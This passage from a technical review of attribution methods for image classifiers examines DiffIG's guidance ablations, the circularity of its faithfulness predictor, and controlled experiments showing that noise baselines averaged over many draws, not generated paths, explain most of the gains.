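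The listing doesn't identify the classifiers, and scores vary a lot from one classifier to another, so we can't conclude from the 0.571, for example, that DiffIG beats Blur IG, which scored 0.546 on pets with ResNet18 in the tests of Spectral IG. Kavak and Wachinger cite the only score with a named classifier, a best DiffID of 0.639 on Oxford-IIIT Pet with VGG16.

### How much the guidance contributes

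The most informative evidence comes from DiffIG's ablations, which Kavak and Wachinger reinterpret. Kim and colleagues varied the two guidance weights on a grid for each of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. With both weights at zero, DiffIG still reached 96 to 99 percent of its best DiffID score. For example, on Oxford-IIIT Pet with VGG16, the score fell from 0.639 to 0.633.

However, guidance can account for a larger share of the improvement over a competitor than of the best score itself. If a simple competitor scored 0.60 in the same test, the guidance would account for 0.006 of a gain of 0.039, or about 15 percent. But the best score in a grid is partly due to luck, so the true benefit of the guidance could be smaller than the gap suggests. In either case, most of the method's score comes from something other than guidance.

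At zero guidance weight, DiffIG is an unguided diffusion model that imitates stick-breaking paths. A few lines of code can sample such paths exactly, as SPI does, so a diffusion model that has learned them perfectly only adds computing time, and an imperfect one also adds errors. The missing control would sample stick-breaking paths directly in the same latent space, decode them and average the maps. If its score matched that of unguided DiffIG, the diffusion model would be unnecessary for the unguided score.

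The gains seem more likely to come from averaging. DiffID rose substantially as Kim and colleagues sampled more paths. They also tried Best-of-N, which generates $N$ paths and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, but it did much worse than averaging many paths.

A simple noise model accounts for this. If each map is a common signal plus independent noise as strong as the signal, a single map has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal, and the average of 16 maps has a correlation of 0.97. Picking the best of the 16 helps only if some maps are much less noisy than others. When the noise is also independent across the 50,176 pixels, its total energy varies by less than 1 percent from map to map, so the best map is barely better than the rest. Real attribution noise is correlated between pixels, so selection could help more, but only if the predictor can identify the better map.

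Kavak and Wachinger conclude that averaging over random timetables produces the benefit, and they use SPI from a Gaussian baseline as a generator-free control in their experiments. The ablations support their conclusion about guidance well, but don't separate the effect of averaging from that of the autoencoder, which could also contribute, as it did for MA-GIG on pets.

### Training on the test

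The faithfulness predictor learns to estimate the gap between insertion and deletion, which is almost the same quantity that DiffID measures. The main difference is that the predictor estimates the gap from noisy latent paths, while DiffID computes it on finished images. A high DiffID therefore isn't independent evidence that the guidance makes maps more faithful. If blacking out grass happens to disrupt a classifier's predictions, the predictor can learn to favor paths that give the grass more credit, and the resulting maps will score higher on DiffID.

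This objection and the previous one partly offset each other. Removing the guidance lowers the score by only 1 to 4 percent, so steering toward the metric can't have inflated it by much more than that. The circularity undermines the case for the guidance but doesn't account for most of DiffIG's score. Choosing other settings by their DiffID could still have raised the score.

A metric that was not used in training would give stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues computed one such metric, faithfulness correlation, for 370 pet photographs with ResNet18. The scores were all practically zero, at −0.0025 for DiffIG, −0.0042 for Adversarial Gradient Integration and −0.0093 for Guided IG.

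That result doesn't support DiffIG, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the test used the absolute values of the scores. Suppose one pixel contributes +1 to the output and another −1. Removing the first lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 1, but both have an absolute score of 1, so even a perfect map would do badly on such pixels. Kavak and Wachinger respond to this problem by using signed scores in their own benchmark, but they don't include DiffIG in it.

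### What steering could still be good for

Kim and colleagues say a main purpose of DiffIG is to give users control at the time of explanation. Users can change the guidance weights without retraining, and can add a new preference by training one more predictor while keeping the path model. This could be useful when several ways of dividing credit are equally defensible. For example, a radiologist with little time might prefer the one that concentrates credit in a few regions, as long as the software discloses that preference.

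Steering could also measure how much an explanation depends on the path. One would guide the sampler first toward paths that give a chosen region as much credit as possible, then toward paths that give it as little as possible. If the region ranks high both times, its importance doesn't depend much on the path. SPI's spread across random paths is a weaker check, since random draws rarely reach these extremes.

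The same freedom makes it easy for users to get the explanation they hoped for. In the example of $x_1x_2$, a predictor that rewards credit for $x_1$ would favor paths on which $x_1$ moves last, and could push the score of $x_1$ from 1/2 toward 1. The scores would still add up to the change in output, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem. A user who rewards credit on the lesion will tend to get a map that highlights the lesion, even if the classifier relied partly on a label in the corner of the scan.

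## Controlled tests: is it the generated path or the noise baseline?

Unlike the path in ordinary IG, a path from an inverted generator starts from noise instead of a black image and is curved instead of straight. In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger published an experiment that separates the effects of these two differences. They replaced the parts of the generative method with simpler ones, one at a time, and checked whether the attribution maps got worse.

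### The set-up

The test photographs come from ImageNet (1,000, one per class), Oxford-IIIT Pet (1,480, 40 per breed) and Oxford Flowers-102 (1,020, ten per kind of flower). Kavak and Wachinger test each dataset with two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, which makes six settings. They use only photographs that the classifier classifies correctly, and they explain the raw score of the correct class.

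The flow model PixelDiT generates fairly straight paths, while OpenAI's diffusion model with DDIM inversion generates more curved ones. Both kinds of path have about 100 steps and end at the real photograph.

Nine measures score the maps. Deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation, the pointing game and RandomLogit work as described earlier. Monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate sort the 150,528 pixel values by attribution score, split them into 48 equal groups and check whether groups with larger scores affect the output more. The last two measures count how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the object's outline. Flowers-102 has no outlines, so each comparison has 48 tests per generator.

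Each paired test checks whether the average per-photograph difference between two methods' scores could plausibly be zero. Both generators together give 96 tests per comparison, so about five would be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if there were no real differences. To prevent these false positives, Kavak and Wachinger apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test.

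### Taking the generator apart

The experiment compares five configurations:

1. **Generated path.** The path runs from the photograph's own inverted noise image through the generator's intermediate images.
2. **Chord.** A straight line joins the same noise image to the photograph.
3. **Borrowed noise.** The program shuffles the inverted noise images among the photographs and draws a straight line from another photograph's noise. The collection of baselines stays the same, and only the pairing changes.
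4. **Fresh noise.** The baseline is a new draw of Gaussian noise, with values outside the range from −1 to 1 clamped to its ends. The line is straight, and no generator is involved.
5. **Sixteen fresh draws.** The map is the average of sixteen straight-line maps, each from its own noise image.

These are the average scores over the six settings:

| Configuration | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | RandomLogit (lower is better) |
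|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| PixelDiT: generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| PixelDiT: chord | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.546 |
| PixelDiT: borrowed noise | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.068 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion: generated path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
| Diffusion: chord | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.067 | 0.572 |
| Diffusion: borrowed noise | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.066 | 0.549 |
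| One fresh Gaussian draw | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| Sixteen fresh draws | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Both generated paths clearly beat IG from black on deletion and insertion, so the published gains over ordinary IG are plausible. But the PixelDiT chord achieves over 99 percent of the generated path's improvement on deletion and 96 percent on insertion. With the diffusion model, the chord improves on IG from black by more than the generated path does.

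The paired tests give the number of wins for each side:

| Comparison | PixelDiT: wins, unclear, losses | Diffusion: wins, unclear, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chord against generated path | 10, 25, 13 | 33, 12, 3 |
| Borrowed noise against chord from own noise | 16, 28, 4 | 17, 28, 3 |
| Borrowed noise against generated path | 19, 20, 9 | 36, 10, 2 |
| Fresh noise against generated path | 23, 20, 5 | 40, 8, 0 |

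### Does the bend help?

For the diffusion model, replacing the generated path with its chord, the straight line between its endpoints, improves deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation in all six settings. This is strong evidence against this particular path, but the bend may not be the only reason. The generated path also ends with a corrective jump to the photograph, which the chord avoids. PixelDiT uses a more accurate solver, and its path performs no worse than its chord overall. Repeating the diffusion test with a more accurate inversion would show how much of the gap in scores comes from the jump.

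The results on PixelDiT are more even. The chord's ten wins are all six RandomLogit tests and four localization tests on pets. Six of its thirteen losses are on monotonicity correlation, where the generated path wins in every setting and averages 0.277 against the chord's 0.241. The other seven are spread across deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and localization.

The monotonicity result is the best evidence that a generated path helps, because it is so consistent. It is less clear that a good path leads to a good result on this measure, since Input×Gradient has the best average, 0.375, and uses no path. The measure also seems unaffected by the sign of the attributions, since signed and absolute gradients get identical results in all six settings. A map could therefore do well on it while confusing evidence for the class with evidence against it.

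Counting wins also hides their size. With a thousand photographs or more per setting, a paired test can detect very small differences. On flowers with ResNet-50, the PixelDiT path beats its chord on deletion by 0.0035. On pets with the transformer, the diffusion chord beats its path by 0.047, more than thirteen times as much, but each result counts as one win. The 48 tests are not independent, because they reuse the same photographs and maps. Kavak and Wachinger also point out that an unclear result doesn't mean two methods are equally good, since they set no threshold for equivalence.

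### Does a photograph need its own noise?

In Zhang and colleagues' theory, optimal transport assigns each photograph its own starting noise. If that pairing makes the baseline especially suitable, using another photograph's noise should make the attribution map worse. Instead, it improves the map by lowering the deletion area in all 12 combinations of setting and generator. Across all measures, another photograph's noise gives the better result in 33 of 96 tests, and the photograph's own noise does in 7.

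This may be because the optimal pairing keeps the noise image as close as possible to the photograph. In the earlier one-pixel example, a pixel of 0.7 got the baseline 1, so it moved by −0.3 along the path. From unrelated noise that averages 0, it would move by 0.7 on average. Baselines that partly resemble the photograph bring back a milder form of the problem with dark pixels. They could shrink a pixel's displacement or reverse its direction for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Measuring the correlation between each photograph and its inverted noise would test this explanation.

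Kavak and Wachinger say the result directly refutes the coupling hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues. It is strong evidence against own-image pairing as these generators produce it. But the theory concerns the exact optimal pairing, and inverting PixelDiT or a DDIM sampler yields only the pairing the generator learned. Zhang and colleagues also valued transport for making maps more consistent between training runs, which this experiment doesn't measure.

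Without the pairing, the generator adds little. Fresh Gaussian noise performs about as well as borrowed noise, with an average deletion area of 0.127, compared with 0.125 and 0.127 for the two borrowed collections. Fresh noise loses only five tests to the full PixelDiT path, four of them on monotonicity correlation, and none to the diffusion path.

### Why a noise baseline helps

Changing the baseline from black to noise roughly halves the average deletion area for both classifiers, from 0.136 to 0.075 with ResNet-50 and from 0.391 to 0.179 with the transformer.

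Part of the explanation is that IG gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that this happens with every constant-color baseline, so switching to white or green only changes which pixels are missed. A noise baseline doesn't consistently miss one color, but a single noise image still misses some pixels because its values match the photograph's there by chance.

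Clamping makes such matches more common. About 16 percent of Gaussian draws fall below −1 and are clamped to exactly −1, the value for black. With a single draw, roughly one in six color values in a completely black region therefore still gets a score of zero. The chance that a given value scores zero in all sixteen draws is less than one in a trillion.

Sturmfels and colleagues also suggest why averaging over noise gives smoother maps. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a classifier's output can depend on one and not the others. Independent noise breaks that similarity in the waypoints, so the classifier can no longer infer a pixel from its neighbors, and credit may then spread over the whole group. They don't test this hypothesis directly.

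Earlier work had already found a benefit from random baselines before 2026. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that uniform noise and training photographs were better baselines than most alternatives. The 2026 experiment adds a comparison with paths generated from similar noise.

### Averaging over baselines

Expected Gradients averages IG over a whole distribution of baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

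$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; u \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + u(x - x')\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is usually the training data. The program picks a random training photograph and a random point on the line from it to the input, computes one gradient, and repeats. Erion and colleagues needed a cheap method because they wanted to penalize undesirable attributions while training a network. Full IG requires tens or hundreds of gradients per image at every training step, whereas one random sample per step was enough for them. On 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, Expected Gradients beat IG 17 times, mostly by small margins.

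Kavak and Wachinger replace the training photographs with clamped Gaussian noise and call the result Expected Gaussian IG. With $M$ independent noise images, the score is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\,x'^{(m)}\big), \qquad x'^{(m)} = \mathrm{clip}\big(Z^{(m)}, -1, 1\big), \quad Z^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The fresh-noise configuration uses $M = 1$, and the last row of the table of averages uses $M = 16$. The method needs neither training data nor a generator. Its noise is centered on mid-gray. Sturmfels and colleagues also tested Gaussian baselines, but they centered the noise on the photograph, which leaves information about the image in the baseline.

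As with any average over baselines, the scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output for the baselines drawn. With unlimited draws, that average becomes the expected output for clamped noise, so completeness holds in expectation. For example, take $f = x_1x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$ and two random baselines:

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
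| (1, −0.4) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

In the first draw, $x_1$ happens to match its baseline and scores zero, but the second draw offsets this. As the number of draws grows, both scores approach 1/2 and their sum approaches 1. Linearity and implementation invariance also hold, because the baselines don't depend on the classifier.

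Among the methods that ran on both classifiers, Expected Gaussian IG with sixteen draws ranks first on seven of the nine measures. It ranks second on monotonicity correlation, behind Input×Gradient, and on one localization measure, behind Guided IG.

### Equal budgets

Sixteen draws need 1,616 classifier gradients, compared with 101 for one draw, so the gap between 0.090 for sixteen draws and 0.136 for the PixelDiT path doesn't by itself show that noise baselines are better than generated paths. The PixelDiT path also requires running a large generator, so which method is faster depends on the sizes of the two networks. A single draw is the fairer comparison, and it already matches or beats the path on most measures.

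To find out how best to spend extra gradients, Kavak and Wachinger also average random stick-breaking paths, as SPI does, from one fixed noise image. They run this control with a small and a large budget:

| Method | Gradients | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | RandomLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline, straight line | 101 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| One baseline, 9 stick-breaking paths | 108 | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.052 | 0.613 |
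| One baseline, 16 stick-breaking paths | 1,616 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 baselines, straight lines | 1,616 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

With the large budget, new baselines beat new paths in 40 of 48 tests and lose one. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated, but with the small budget of a hundred gradients, nine coarse stick-breaking paths beat a single straight line on deletion and insertion. The straight line has the better average on the other seven measures. The tests omit the obvious control of nine or more noise baselines with a straight line of about eleven steps each, so it is unknown whether averaging over baselines is worthwhile with the small budget.

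The table also gives a rough estimate of how much averaging contributes on its own. Replacing one straight line with sixteen stick-breaking paths, without changing the baseline, gives 76 percent of the deletion gain from using sixteen baselines, 63 percent of the insertion gain, and only 3 percent of the gain in faithfulness correlation. New baselines therefore matter most for metrics that depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

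RandomLogit shows a similar contrast. All maps from one baseline contain the same random factor $x_i - x'_i$, regardless of class. This shared speckle probably makes maps for different classes look alike. Using more baselines can remove it, but using more paths from the same baseline can't.

However, the stick-breaking control may not have used the best setting. Its concentration was $\alpha = 1$, whereas Jeon and colleagues got their best insertion and deletion scores with $\alpha = 10$ and a black baseline.

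Expected Gradients is hard to compare with the Gaussian method for a related reason. In the same benchmark it scored 0.174 on deletion, worse than one Gaussian draw, and 0.372 on insertion, better than one draw. But it takes a single gradient per baseline, while the Gaussian method takes about a hundred. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using photographs instead of noise from the effect of how the gradients are allocated. Sturmfels and colleagues had already warned that random baselines need more samples than constant ones, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

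A cheaper form of averaging exists, but it solves a different problem. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over baselines spread along the single line from $x'$ to $x$. A baseline placed at fraction $s$ of the line uses only the gradients beyond $s$, so later gradients enter the average more often. For evenly spread baselines the result is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + u(x-x')\big)\,du,$$

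which costs no more than one run of IG. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third. But the weight $u$ shrinks the scores too. With a constant gradient, a score falls to 50 percent of its IG value and the typical error to 58 percent, so the relative error grows by about 15 percent. Pixels that match the original baseline also still score zero. Averaging over independent noise images has neither drawback.

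### The mean-color fill

All five faithfulness measures fill removed pixels with the mean color. This may favor noise baselines over black ones, because the mean color is close to the noise average of 0. On the scale from −1 to 1, ImageNet's mean is −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue. The fill gives no obvious advantage to a generated path over its chord.

A linear classifier, $f = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, shows why this could matter. Replacing pixel $i$ with mid-gray lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Expected Gaussian IG approaches this value as the number of draws grows, while IG from a black baseline gives $w_i(x_i + 1)$.

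Suppose one pixel has the value −0.9 and the weight −2, and another has the value 0.2 and the weight 1. Replacing each with mid-gray lowers the output by 1.8 and 0.2, respectively. IG from black gives them −0.2 and 1.2, so it ranks them in the wrong order for this test. If the test filled pixels with black instead, IG's order would be right.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for linear models. IG is among the best possible methods on deletion when deleted pixels are filled with zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test instead adds uniform noise to the pixels. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods with ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion ranking changed a great deal with the fill.

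Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the classifier's training data. Subtracting one curve from the other had made rankings much more consistent for Blücher and colleagues, but it didn't fully solve the problem with this larger set of methods. Picard and colleagues don't consider generated fills neutral either. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow around them, a generator filling in the background will add more snow.

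The fill probably exaggerates the gap between black and noise baselines, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the pointing game and RandomLogit use no fill and also improve with noise. In the pointing game, the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object for 71 percent of photographs with IG from black, 81 percent with one Gaussian draw and 85 percent with sixteen.

The benchmark also doesn't test a straight path from a constant gray image. For a linear classifier, averaging over noise approximates that path but takes more compute, so part of the gain from sixteen draws could come from approximating gray more closely. If gray performed as well as sixteen noise images on a real classifier, the randomness would be unnecessary. Comparing the two using black, gray, blurred and noise fills would settle the question.

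### Methods outside the test

The experiment covers deterministic paths that come from inverting a generator. Kavak and Wachinger do not run DDPath or DiffIG. They also leave out paths through an autoencoder's latent space, such as Manifold IG and MA-GIG, but say the same step-by-step controls should be applied to those paths.

Those methods could behave differently. DiffIG averages many paths, which an inverted generator can't easily do because it produces only one path per photograph. A latent path changes groups of pixels together, which helped in the MA-GIG tests on pets when combined with the guided order. Each method would need its own controls: a straight path between the same endpoints, the same number of averaged maps, and random paths that need no trained generator.
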